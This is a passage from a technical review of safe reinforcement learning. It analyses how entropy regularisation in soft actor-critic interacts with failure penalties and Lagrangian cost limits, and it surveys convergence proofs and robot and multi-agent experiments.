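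By the same reasoning, actions that lead towards such states also become less likely, though the effect weakens with distance. Massiani and his co-authors illustrate this on a small grid with a cliff along part of the bottom edge and a target column on the right. Each move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the target. When a fence removes the actions that lead over the edge, raising the temperature makes the most likely path longer and moves it further from the cliff. An agent on the left that maximises only entropy heads for the top-left corner and never sets out for the target.

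They also prove that a higher temperature never lowers the total discounted entropy of the best safe policy. Let π₁ be the best safe policy at temperature α₁ and π₂ the best at a higher temperature α₂, with returns G₁ and G₂ and total entropies S₁ and S₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own temperature, so

G₁ + α₁S₁ ≥ G₂ + α₁S₂

G₂ + α₂S₂ ≥ G₁ + α₂S₁.

Adding the two lines cancels the returns and leaves (α₂ − α₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≥ 0, so S₂ is at least S₁. As the temperature goes to infinity, the policy approaches the safe policy with the most entropy.

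Massiani and colleagues treat total entropy as a measure of how many safe options the agent keeps open over time. Adding up the viable actions in each visited state would be misleading, because a state can have many viable actions that nearly all lead to states with few. They argue that an agent with more options is less likely to fail when outside noise disturbs its actions. Their simulations support the link between total entropy and resistance to noise, but they have not proved it. Eysenbach and Levine's theorems concern a different kind of robustness, since they give guarantees about the return and not the constraint.

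The preference for freedom of action also led Zhang and colleagues' agent into a bad state. It helps with safety only if the freer states are also safer, and a failure state can offer a lot of freedom. In the version of the grid without a fence, an agent that falls off the cliff stays there but can keep choosing among four actions that do nothing. It receives the full entropy bonus and no longer loses reward for moving. Until the designer adds a penalty, a cliff square has exactly the same value as a target square. Ending the episode at failure removes this bonus, which amounts to an extra penalty that grows with the temperature.

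### What a finite penalty can recover

Excluding unsafe actions requires knowing which they are, and an agent that learns by trial usually does not. The obvious substitute is to penalise failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, without an entropy term, and for a bounded reward and a fixed set of failure states, any sufficiently large finite penalty makes every optimal policy of the penalised problem both safe and optimal for the constrained problem.

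This is consistent with the delivery robot, which stopped making deliveries once the penalty exceeded 81. Every route carried some risk of a near miss, so if near misses are strictly forbidden, parking is the best safe policy. A large penalty enforces the constraint as written, even if the designer did not mean it literally.

With an entropy term, no finite penalty can reduce an unviable action's probability to zero, as a safe policy requires, because the softmax gives every action a positive probability. But the 2025 paper proves that, at any fixed temperature, a large enough penalty makes every unviable action as rare as the designer wants and brings the other probabilities as close as desired to those of the constrained policy.

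The proof compares two bounds on the soft Q-values in a viable state:

Q(viable action) ≥ v

Q(unviable action) ≤ u + αw − λm.

The first holds because the agent could follow a deterministic safe policy from then on, which collects no entropy and incurs no penalty. In the second, u bounds the reward the agent could still collect, αw bounds the entropy, and m is the smallest discounted cost it could incur on the way to failure and afterwards. None of v, u, w and m depends on α or λ. Since at least one viable action exists, an unviable action has a probability of at most

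exp([u − v + αw − λm]/α).

To keep this below a chosen δ, it is enough that

λ > [u − v + α(w + ln(1/δ))]/m.

The sufficient penalty therefore grows linearly with the temperature, as it did in the one-state example. A high enough temperature thus makes any fixed penalty insufficient, which the calculations on the cliff grid confirm.

The constant m can be very small if the cost arrives only at the moment of failure. If a crash becomes unavoidable 20 steps before it happens, discounting at γ = 0.9 shrinks the penalty to about an eighth, so the designer needs to make the penalty about eight times larger. Starting the cost as soon as the agent loses control avoids this. A huge penalty does no harm in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that it can cause numerical instability when a neural network learns the values.

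A finite penalty can be enough if the designer cares only about the policy's most likely action, its *mode*. With K actions, the mode has a probability of at least 1/K, so it must be viable once every unviable action has a probability below 1/K. A larger penalty also makes the mode match the constrained policy's mode, because the remaining error becomes too small to change which action ranks highest.

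A safe mode is a much weaker property than a safe policy. Suppose A is the only unsafe action in the example with A, B, C and D. Any penalty above 0.2 makes B and C more likely than A, but at a penalty just over 0.2 and a temperature of 0.5, an agent that samples its actions still takes A about 30 per cent of the time. The guarantee suits a robot whose designer switches off the randomness after training, but it gives little protection during training or to any system that keeps sampling.

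Massiani and colleagues advise against annealing the temperature α if robustness matters, because annealing removes the incentive to keep away from the constraint. They also caution that too high a temperature can stop the agent from finishing a task whose only route is risky.

### SAC with a price on cost

In practice, designers often set a limit on expected cost and let training find the penalty. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, combined this with SAC to teach a four-legged robot to walk. Falls could damage the motors, and standing up again took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole practice walk, so they limited the robot's tilt to 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways. The method, now known as *SAC-Lagrangian*, extends easily from a limit at every step to a limit on total expected cost.

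Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, describe the version with two automatically adjusted weights. In this report's notation, it looks for

max over π, min over α ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) + α[H(π) − H̄] − λ[J_c(π) − d],

where H̄ is the required entropy and d is the cost limit. Each round of training has five parts:

1. Update a reward critic, Q_r, which includes future entropy.
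2. Update a separate cost critic, Q_c, which does not.
3. Adjust the actor to raise the average of Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a) − α ln π(a|s).
4. Raise α if the policy's entropy is below H̄, and lower it if it is above.
5. Raise λ if the expected cost is above d, and lower it if it is below.

For given multipliers α and λ, the actor's target is the penalised softmax, proportional to exp((Q_r − λQ_c)/α). Where few actions are safe, raising λ therefore concentrates the target on those actions, while raising α spreads it over more of them and over unsafe actions too.

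The method adapts to different kinds of constraint. Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, use it for timed requirements, such as visiting each of two regions within every few steps. They first train the agent on the constraint alone, because it might otherwise pursue reward early on and rarely experience meeting the requirement. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, start from the same Lagrangian but adjust λ according to the worst recent episodes instead of the average.

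Designers usually choose the cost limit and the entropy target separately. The cost limit reflects how much risk is acceptable, while the entropy target in Ikemoto and Ushio's version depends on the number of action dimensions. This procedure does not check whether one policy can satisfy both.

### When the two requirements conflict

Suppose a state has one safe action and three unsafe ones, and the designer allows at most 5 per cent unsafe choices. Entropy then cannot exceed about 0.25 nats, as calculated above. If the designer also sets a minimum entropy of 0.5 nats, no policy can meet both limits, because that much entropy requires at least 12 per cent unsafe choices. The usual target for discrete actions, 1.36 nats in this case, would require at least 64 per cent.

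The update rules determine how the multipliers change next. The derivation below is for an idealised case and is not an experimental result. It assumes that the three unsafe actions each have reward 1 and cost 1, that the safe action has reward 0.2 and cost 0, and that the policy moves to the exact penalised softmax after every small change in the multipliers.

| Unsafe choices | Temperature α | Penalty weight λ |
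|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Rises | Falls, unless already zero |
| Between 5% and 12% | Rises | Rises |
| Above 12% | Falls, unless already zero | Rises |

The multipliers α and λ never both settle. When fewer than 5 per cent of choices are unsafe, α rises and λ falls, which makes unsafe choices more common. When more than 12 per cent are unsafe, λ keeps rising until it exceeds the 0.8 difference in reward, and unsafe choices then become rarer. The policy ends up between 5 and 12 per cent, where both multipliers grow without limit.

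The policy itself does settle, because it depends on the ratio (0.8 − λ)/α. For this ratio to stay constant, λ − 0.8 has to grow in proportion to α. With ε for the share of unsafe choices and equal step sizes for the two multipliers, the condition is

(ε − 0.05)/(0.5 − H) = ln(3(1 − ε)/ε).

The left side is the growth of λ relative to α, and the right side is the ratio that produces ε under the softmax. Solving the equation gives about 11.4 per cent unsafe choices and an entropy of 0.48 nats. The agent nearly reaches its entropy target, but its cost is more than twice the limit. If the steps in λ are ten times as large as those in α, the figures become 8.7 per cent and 0.39 nats. The learning rates, which designers choose for other reasons, therefore determine which requirement the policy violates more.

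Meanwhile, the task reward eventually has little effect on the choice of action, because the difference of 0.8 stays fixed while α and λ grow. If one unsafe action earned more than the other two, the policy would gradually stop preferring it. The penalty settles at about 3.1 times the temperature but keeps growing relative to the reward. The entropy term prevents entropy collapse here, but the policy exceeds the cost limit and eventually stops optimising for the task.

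No experiment in the sources discussed here isolates this conflict, but there is evidence for parts of it. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which gives each state its own multiplier, proves that the multiplier goes to infinity in states where no policy can meet the limit. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes training SAC-Lagrangian on a task where one behavioural constraint went unsatisfied for a long time. The constraint's multiplier kept growing, the critic's error diverged, and performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept the multiplier and the critic's error under control. Normalisation would also remove the numerical problem in the four-action example, but it could not make the two requirements compatible.

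The temperature α can also fall uncontrollably. In the game MsPacman, Xu and colleagues set an entropy target of 0.022 nats, but the policy's entropy levelled off near 0.1. They attribute this to actions with nearly identical effects. Because entropy stayed above the target, α fell exponentially.

Standard analyses of multiplier methods rule out such cases by assumption. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), for example, relies on *Slater's condition*, which requires that a single policy satisfy all the constraints with some margin. A designer who adds an entropy target to a cost limit has to check that one policy can meet both with some margin, even if each is easy to meet alone.

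### Choosing compatible requirements

One solution is to keep α fixed, which makes entropy a preference instead of a requirement. In the four-action example with α = 0.5, λ would need to reach only about 2.8, though training may not find this value. The policy would then make unsafe choices exactly 5 per cent of the time and have 0.25 nats of entropy, the most the limit allows. *Meta SAC-Lag* (2024) also avoids treating α as a second constraint multiplier, but instead tunes it by estimating how changes to it affect later performance.

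Another option is to lower the entropy target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a more conservative target for safety-critical control, or a separate safety layer that checks actions. To set the target low enough, the designer must know at least roughly how many actions are safe. Kobayashi's slack variable cannot make this reduction because it can only raise the target for a state.

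SAC averages entropy over states, which makes outright conflict less common. If half the states have a ceiling of 0.25 nats and the other half allow all four actions, the average ceiling is 0.82 nats and a target of 0.5 is feasible. But SAC uses a single temperature, which rises for both kinds of state when average entropy falls below the target. Unless λ rises too, the agent becomes more random in the dangerous states as well as the harmless ones.

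## Whether entropy makes constrained training converge

Even when one policy can meet every requirement, training may never settle on it. A multiplier method adjusts the policy and the penalty weight together, so the best choice for each keeps shifting as the other changes. An entropy term can damp the resulting swings, and several groups have proved that, under certain conditions, the last policy of a training run comes close to the best policy that stays within the limit.

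### Why the best policy may have to be random

Without a cost limit, some deterministic policy is always optimal. A limit can leave every deterministic policy either over the limit or more cautious than necessary, as it did for the delivery robot that took the shortcut on one trip in six. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, describe a case in which the best policy also depends on where the agent is likely to start.

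The agent makes a single choice and has a safety budget, which must be at least zero on average. If it starts on the right, it earns 1 and adds one unit to the budget whatever it does. If it starts on the left, it can stay, which earns nothing and leaves the budget unchanged, or move, which earns 1 but uses one unit. If it starts on the left three times in four, the right starts add a quarter of a unit on average, enough to let it move in one third of the left starts. Doing so is the only optimal policy. The agent could always move if the two starts were equally likely, and never if it always started on the left.

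As with the delivery robot, a fixed penalty weight λ does not make this policy the only optimal one. At λ = 1 every mixture is equally good, and an ordinary algorithm will often return a deterministic policy.

### How the policy and the multiplier chase each other

An even smaller problem shows what happens when λ changes during training. One action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the other has neither, and the expected cost may be at most 0.5. If p is the probability of the first action, the return and the cost both equal p, so the best policy has p = 0.5. The Lagrangian is

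p − λ(p − 0.5) = (1 − λ)p + 0.5λ.

The greedy policy, which simply maximises this, jumps from p = 1 to p = 0 as λ crosses 1. The multiplier follows the update

λ ← λ + η(p − 0.5),

where η is the step size. With η = 0.2 and λ starting at 0.95, the policy takes the costly action every time and λ rises to 1.05. The policy then never takes it, λ falls back to 0.95, and the cycle repeats forever.

With an entropy term, the maximiser is the penalised softmax, which for two actions is

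p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/α)).

At α = 0.1, p falls smoothly from 0.73 at λ = 0.9 to 0.5 at λ = 1 and 0.27 at λ = 1.1. The table shows how often each policy takes the costly action over the first four updates.

| Update | Greedy | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.3% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 0% | 0.8% | 56.3% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.3% | 53.2% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.8% | 51.6% |

A little entropy is not always enough for training to converge. Near λ = 1, raising λ by a small amount δ lowers p by δ/(4α), so each update multiplies the distance from λ = 1 by 1 − η/(4α). The distance shrinks only if η < 8α, so with η = 0.2 the temperature α must be above 0.025.

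The greedy policy does have the right cost on average. Ding and colleagues point out that most earlier guarantees for multiplier methods concern such averages, or a mixture that draws one of the past policies at random. For a single decision, drawing one of the two greedy policies at random is equivalent to p = 0.5. But over ten such decisions, a policy drawn at the start would incur a cost of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, while a policy that randomises at each decision would usually incur a cost near 5. The mixture also requires storing all the past policies.

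### Regularising both the policy and the multiplier

Ding and colleagues add a term for each side of the chase. Written with costs, their regularised Lagrangian is

L_α(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) + α[H(π) + ½λ²],

where H(π) is the total discounted entropy. The policy maximises this quantity and the multiplier minimises it. The entropy term gives each λ a single best policy, and the squared term gives each policy a single best λ. They prove that there is exactly one *saddle point*, a pair in which neither the policy nor the multiplier can do better by changing alone.

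Each round of training changes both at once:

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(η Q_t(s, a))

λ_{t+1} = (1 − ηα)λ_t + η(J_c(π_t) − d).

Here Q_t is the long-run value of (reward − λ_t × cost − α ln π_t), so an action gains value as its probability falls. The factor 1 − ηα shrinks the multiplier slightly towards zero. The method also keeps λ within a fixed range and every action's probability above a small floor.

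In the two-action problem with η = 0.1 and no regularisation, one can calculate that a small swing around the solution takes about 126 of these updates and grows by about 17 per cent each cycle. At α = 0.05, it shrinks by more than a third each cycle. At α = 0.01, it still grows by about 3 per cent, because swings die out only if α exceeds roughly η/8, or 0.0125.

Ding and colleagues saw the same pattern on a randomly generated problem with a discount factor of 0.9. At a step size of 0.1, temperatures of 0.1 and 0.05 damped the oscillation, but 0.01 did not. When they cut the step size to 0.01, the run with a temperature of 0.01 oscillated less and reached the best return of the three, but all the runs converged more slowly. This is modest evidence because it comes from runs of about 1,060 policy updates on one problem small enough for a table of values.

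Their main theorem assumes Slater's condition and exact values rather than sample estimates. The distance to the saddle point combines the KL divergence between the policies with the squared gap between the multipliers. The initial distance decays by a factor of exp(−ηα) per update, leaving an error proportional to η/α if the other constants stay fixed. A designer therefore needs a small α to stay close to the original problem and an even smaller η to stay close to the saddle point.

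They set the temperature α in proportion to ε² and η in proportion to ε⁴ to bring both the return and the cost within an error ε of what the original problem requires. The number of updates then grows as 1/ε⁶, apart from logarithmic factors. Making the error ten times smaller therefore requires a temperature a hundred times smaller and about a million times as many updates.

The squared term also makes the policy exceed the cost limit by αλ at any saddle point where λ is above zero and below its maximum. In the two-action problem at α = 0.1, p is 0.596 instead of 0.5. Ding and colleagues correct for this excess by training against a slightly stricter limit. In their experiment, a safety margin of 0.1 was enough for the final policy to meet the original limit.

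The same paper also presents an *optimistic* method, which hardly oscillated even though it has no entropy term. It takes a trial step, then uses the gradient found there for the real one. Its final return was slightly higher than that of the regularised method. Its theorem gives much faster convergence, but the rate depends on constants that can be very unfavourable in some problems, and the theorem assumes that every state is a possible starting state.

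### A dual function without a corner

Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, had earlier used entropy to make the search for λ easier. They study the *dual function* D(λ), the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given λ. The best multiplier is the λ that minimises D(λ).

In the two-action problem without entropy, D(λ) is 1 − 0.5λ below λ = 1 and 0.5λ above it. This makes a V shape, and the slope jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 at the minimum. With entropy it becomes

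D(λ) = 0.5λ + α ln(1 + exp((1 − λ)/α)),

which rounds off the corner. The slope now changes by at most 1/(4α) per unit of λ, so gradient descent with a small enough fixed step converges. Ying and colleagues prove that the dual function is smooth in this sense for constrained MDPs in general, with a bound on the change in slope that is proportional to 1/α.

They also prove that an almost optimal multiplier yields an almost optimal policy for the regularised problem. This can fail without entropy. At λ = 0.999, for example, the V-shaped function is only 0.0005 above its minimum, but the greedy policy has a cost of 1, twice the limit. With entropy, if D(λ) is within a small δ of its minimum, the errors in the regularised return and the cost are at most proportional to √δ.

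Their algorithm has two loops. The inner loop holds λ fixed and trains the policy almost to its optimum with *natural policy gradient*, which scales each step by how much it changes the action probabilities. The outer loop then adjusts λ, using momentum to speed up the search. For the original problem, they set α in proportion to ε, and the total number of updates grows as 1/ε². With only one constraint, the algorithm can instead find λ by repeatedly halving an interval, and the number of updates grows only as the square of ln(1/ε).

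These rates again require exact values and Slater's condition. Ying and colleagues also assume that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. A delivery robot that always parks never reaches the aisles, so its problem would meet the last condition only if runs could start anywhere. The paper's main text reports no experiments.

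### Counting every violation

A robot that learns on a real factory floor can cause harm before training ends. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, therefore ask how much the policies used during training violate the constraints in total. The usual measure, which they call weak regret, adds up

d − J_c(π_k)

with its sign reversed over all episodes k, so an overly cautious episode cancels a violation. Strong regret adds up only the positive violations. It treats shortfalls in return in the same way.

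Suppose the greedy policy in the two-action problem alternates between p = 1 and p = 0 for 1,000 episodes. The violations are +0.5 and −0.5 in turn, so the weak regret is zero. The strong regret is 250. The weak regret for return is also zero, because the unsafe policy earns 0.5 more than the best permitted policy and the cautious one earns 0.5 less.

Müller and colleagues use the regularised Lagrangian of Ding and colleagues, but prove convergence without imposing a minimum on the action probabilities. This gives the policy update a simple formula, whereas enforcing the minimum would require solving a small optimisation problem at each update. They also allow several constraints, which they regard as a non-trivial extension because they have to bound the violation of each constraint separately. Ding and colleagues had said that their theory extends readily to that case.

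The agent does not know the environment's dynamics, so it builds a model from the episodes it has seen and treats uncertain options optimistically so that it will explore them. For problems with finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length and a policy satisfying Slater's condition, the researchers prove that strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average violation per episode therefore tends to zero. Early episodes may still violate the limits badly, so the guarantee alone would not make it safe to train a robot near people.

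In simple simulated environments, the regularised algorithm's strong regret grew sublinearly, as the theorem predicts, while the unregularised algorithms' strong regret did not. So errors did cancel in those training runs, and the entropy and squared terms together reduced this cancellation.

### From dual descent to a single loop

The two-loop method of Ying and colleagues has a better convergence rate than the single-loop method of Ding and colleagues, but it must solve a reinforcement-learning problem nearly exactly before each change in λ. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects the two approaches and removes the assumption that every policy visits every state.

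They start from *dual descent*, in which the inner loop trains the policy and the outer loop moves λ. Adding a squared term for λ gives a rate of 1/ε² without momentum. They then cut the inner loop to a single policy update. This can work because a small change in λ moves the best policy only a little, so a policy already close to it needs only a small correction. A bound on the remaining gap shows that the errors do not build up if λ moves slowly enough.

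With one policy update per multiplier update, the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁵. Training the initial policy until it is close to optimal for the initial λ improves this to 1/ε³·⁵. With n policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ⁿ, which is 2.75 for two updates and 2.375 for three, so most of the benefit of a long inner loop comes from the first few updates. Lu and colleagues report a corresponding exponent of 10 for Müller and colleagues' method.

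These results all cover several constraints at once and set α in proportion to ε. They still require Slater's condition, and the rates above hold for exact values in problems with finitely many states and actions. After the last change to λ, the algorithm also trains a policy for that fixed λ, and the designer deploys this policy.

Lu and colleagues first tested their method on a two-action problem whose best policy takes the rewarded action 30 per cent of the time. An unregularised multiplier method was still oscillating after 1,000 updates, whereas theirs, with α = 0.01, converged towards the best policy. They then compared their method with five earlier ones on a cliff-walking task (21 states, four actions) and a treasure hunt (25 states, two actions), tuning the settings of every method by grid search. Theirs approached the best permitted return fastest and did not oscillate. These problems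 are far smaller than a typical robot task.

### How much randomness is left at the end

These theorems bound how far the final policy's return and cost can be from the best achievable within the limit, but none guarantees a particular level of entropy. High entropy can even become unlikely, because α has to shrink as the required accuracy increases. Ying and colleagues prove that the earlier bound of α ln K/(1 − γ) on the return lost to the entropy term also holds with constraints. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with four actions and γ = 0.9, a designer using this bound would set α to about 0.007. Without a squared term for λ, the solution is a softmax of net values, so an action whose long-run net value is 0.1 below the best action's would be about a million times less likely than the best action. Lu and colleagues set α to 0.0001 in their two larger tests, where a difference of 0.001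 makes an action about 22,000 times less likely.

The two-action problem separates randomness due to the temperature from randomness due to the cost limit. The table gives the exact solution of Ding and colleagues' regularised Lagrangian, first with the original cost limit of 0.5 and then with a limit of 1, which every policy meets.

| α | Costly action, limit 0.5 | Entropy (nats) | Costly action, limit 1 | Entropy (nats) |
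|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2% | 0.62 | 73.1% | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 59.6% | 0.67 | 99.995% | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 51.0% | 0.69 | about 100% | about 0 |

Lowering the temperature raises the entropy slightly when the limit is 0.5, because the solution moves towards an even split, but drives it towards zero when the limit is 1. The theorems apply to both cases, so training can converge as they guarantee and still end with a nearly deterministic policy.

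In a larger problem, one cost limit may require very little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* showed that a single constraint need add only one action to an otherwise deterministic policy, so the agent might randomise in only one state out of thousands. An entropy term keeps the agent choosing among exactly tied alternatives, but if one of two corridors is worth slightly more, a small enough temperature will make the agent use it almost every time. A policy that uses one corridor can also have the same return and cost as a policy that uses both, in which case converging to either satisfies the convergence guarantee.

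The analyses also hold the temperature fixed during training. SAC-Lagrangian usually adjusts it to meet an entropy target, so these theorems do not rule out the runaway multipliers that arise when that target conflicts with the cost limit.

Neural networks add errors that a table of exact values does not have. Lu and colleagues extend their result to policies whose logits are a weighted sum of fixed features, but those features must represent the long-run values with an error of at most order ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error in the final policy. Halving ε therefore requires features about 16 times as accurate. Lu and colleagues leave more general function approximation and tests on large control tasks to future work.

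## Experiments with penalties and cost limits in control tasks

The convergence theorems mostly cover problems small enough to store in a table. Researchers have also trained neural networks on simulated robots and games, using an entropy term together with penalties or cost limits. They disagree about whether randomness makes an agent safer, partly because some measured safety during training, while the agent was still acting at random, and others measured it afterwards with the randomness switched off.

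### Balancing and hopping under noise

On the small grid with a fenced cliff, a higher temperature moved the agent's most likely path away from the edge. Massiani and colleagues asked whether keeping this distance also protects an agent from disturbances it never encountered in training.

They trained SAC on two simulated robots at ten fixed temperatures, with 25 runs for each. The first robot is a pendulum that starts upright. It would earn the most reward by leaning at 40 degrees, but its motor is too weak to hold that angle, and leaning beyond 90 degrees ends the episode with a penalty of 90. The second is a one-legged hopper that earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. Losing its upright posture ends the episode with a penalty, which the paper gives as 500 in one place and 300 in another.

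After training, they switched off the policy's own randomness and added uniform noise to every action. The pendulum's torque ranges from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1, so the strongest noise was as large as the strongest command. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure.

| Training temperature | Pendulum, noise ±1 | Pendulum, noise ±1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise ±0.5 | Hopper, noise ±1 |
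|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

The improvement on the pendulum is large and fairly consistent up to a temperature of 0.9. The hopper's results vary much more between runs, with standard deviations that often exceed 30 percentage points. At a temperature of 1, the hopper failed in 11 per cent of episodes even without noise.

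Both robots earned less reward as the temperature rose. The pendulum stood closer to upright, and the hopper moved more slowly. In some high-temperature runs, the hopper stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. Massiani and colleagues call this arguably the most robust behaviour, and it counts as a success in the table. Some of the hopper's improvement therefore comes from runs in which it stopped hopping, which is the safe but useless behaviour a designer would want to avoid.

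The cause of the robustness is also less certain on the robots than on the grid. On the grid, the fence makes a fall impossible, so only the preference for freedom of action can explain why the agent keeps away from the edge. The pendulum can fall, and a higher-temperature policy acts more randomly during training, so it gets more practice at recovering and more penalties for being in positions where a random push would tip it over. Training a second agent with the same amount of added noise but no entropy term would help separate the effect of the noise from that of the preference for freedom of action.

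### The most likely action and the sampled action

These success rates are all for the policy's mode, its most likely action. The full policy can behave quite differently because, at a fixed penalty, a higher temperature also makes unsafe moves more likely, as Massiani and colleagues found on the unfenced cliff.

If an agent walks past all three cliff squares and has a 1 per cent chance of stepping off at each, it falls on about 3 per cent of its trips, even though its most likely path is safe. A higher temperature can therefore make the most likely path safer while making the sampled policy more dangerous.

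The robot experiments do not show where that balance lies, because Massiani and colleagues neither tested sampled policies under noise nor counted failures during training. Their results support using a high temperature for a controller that will run without randomness, but not for a robot that has to learn on a real factory floor.

### Teams that must not collide

In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) argue that policy entropy is harmful when several agents have to cooperate under strict safety limits. Their method, E2C, instead rewards *observation entropy* by giving each agent a bonus for observations it has rarely made in the current episode.

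In the simplest version of the bonus, an observation earns 1 the first time it occurs, 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third, and so on. Four moves to new places earn 4, while waiting in one place for four steps earns about 2.1. An agent can collect this bonus with a deterministic policy.

E2C builds on MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and adds Lagrange multipliers for cost limits on either each agent or the whole team. The researchers tested it in six domains, with ten runs per method.

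| Domain | Task | Source of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-rover exploration | Several rovers must observe the same point at once | Collisions |
| Physical deception | Three agents and an adversary compete for a landmark | Collisions |
| Keep away | Three agents head for a landmark while an adversary pushes them away | Collisions |
| Predator prey | Three agents chase a faster one around obstacles | Collisions |
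| Ant 2x4 | Two agents each control four joints of a running robot | Toppling over or nearing a wall |
| HalfCheetah 2x3 | Two agents each control three joints of a running robot | Nearing moving bombs |

The baselines were unconstrained MAPPO, constrained MAPPO with an entropy bonus, and constrained MAPPO without one. In the rover domain, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO with half the collisions, which matches the headline claim of up to 50 per cent less unsafe behaviour. But unconstrained MAPPO is not trained to avoid collisions, so this comparison does not separate the effect of observation entropy from the effect of having a limit at all.

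One experiment isolates policy entropy by training six rovers with constrained MAPPO, either with an entropy bonus of weight 0.001 or without one. When two rovers had to observe each point and the cost limit was 2, the version with the bonus did worst at the task and stayed over the limit, so its multipliers kept growing. The version without the bonus had slightly fewer collisions than E2C but also learned the task poorly. When each point needed four rovers and the limit was looser, the two versions had similar costs, and E2C did better at the task than either.

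This is evidence of harm from one size of bonus, under one tight limit, in one domain. The failure probably arose in training rather than from the best policy under the objective, because a growing multiplier should eventually outweigh a fixed entropy weight as small as 0.001, and a team that stands still would presumably satisfy the limit. Aydeniz and colleagues did not report the policies' entropy, which might have shown what went wrong.

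E2C's better performance also has several possible causes. The rovers receive their task reward only at the end of an episode, but they receive the novelty bonus throughout. The researchers also weighted the bonus by the value of the points of interest, which gives the rovers information about the task. A reward for novelty can change which actions have a positive advantage, and therefore the direction of the gradients. The researchers' suggested explanation, that observation entropy avoids the problems of policy entropy because it changes only the size of the gradients, therefore cannot hold in general.

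In keep away and predator prey, the constrained baselines were much less reliable than E2C, and their agents often stood still to avoid collisions. In physical deception, all the constrained methods reached similar performance, but E2C with a team limit needed about half as many steps. It also had higher returns and lower costs on both running robots.

Random actions could do more harm in a team because each additional agent raises the chance that at least one makes a mistake. If each agent makes an unsafe random move on 2 per cent of steps, a team of six makes at least one on 11 per cent of steps. Coordination also suffers. If four rovers must hold their positions together and each does so 90 per cent of the time, all four succeed only 66 per cent of the time.

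The results of Aydeniz and colleagues therefore do not contradict the pendulum experiment. Their costs came from teams that were sampling actions during training, whereas the pendulum experiment measured a single agent that had finished training and no longer acted at random.

### What the safety benchmarks record

Much of the work on cost limits uses Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated navigation and running tasks. In some of these tasks, an agent incurs costs for touching or moving hazards, leaving safe regions or exceeding speed limits (*SB-TRPO*, 2025). A common limit is an average total cost of 25 per episode. If each violation costs 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, an agent can break the rules on 2.5 per cent of its steps and still satisfy this limit.

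Such a soft limit permits a random policy. An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation at each step has an average cost of 1, far below the limit of 25, but it commits at least one violation in 63 per cent of episodes. That rate would be unacceptable if the constraint were hard.

Keswani and colleagues compared several methods under this limit. SAC has an entropy term, while TD3, a related algorithm, trains a deterministic policy without one. The researchers tested each algorithm with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier and with one adjusted by a PID controller, a standard way to damp oscillations. The table gives average returns and costs on two running tasks with a speed limit.

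| Method | Entropy term | Ant return | Ant cost | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | Yes | 1,707 ± 136 | 13.7 ± 5.8 | 2,777 ± 3 | 7.2 ± 9.3 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | No | 1,613 ± 444 | 23.9 ± 4.9 | 2,707 ± 77 | 13.8 ± 14.7 |
| SAC with PID | Yes | 1,823 ± 82 | 4.6 ± 1.9 | 2,646 ± 94 | 12.4 ± 1.6 |
| TD3 with PID | No | 2,948 ± 535 | 40.5 ± 9.6 | 2,739 ± 141 | 44.6 ± 0.9 |
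| Safe Langevin SAC | Yes | 3,104 ± 20 | 3.6 ± 0.5 | 2,828 ± 14 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

SAC had a lower cost than TD3 in all four comparisons that used the same kind of multiplier. This suggests that an entropy term is at least compatible with meeting the limit, but it does not prove that entropy lowered the cost, because SAC and TD3 differ in other ways. Other design choices clearly matter too, since the best of the three SAC methods earned almost twice as much reward as the worst on Ant, although all three met the limit. Keswani and colleagues' main comparison does not report policy entropy, so it does not show whether the better runs also had more varied policies.

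*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two versions of a method that replaces the budget for total cost with a constraint applied at each step. On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the maximum-entropy version could earn more reward, but its results depended more on the random seed. The other version, which limits how far each update moves the policy, measured by KL divergence, was generally more cautious and had the best overall balance of return and violations. On CarButton, the maximum-entropy version with a fixed multiplier either missed the cost limit or lost most of its reward, so an entropy term evidently does not remove the need to tune the penalty weight.

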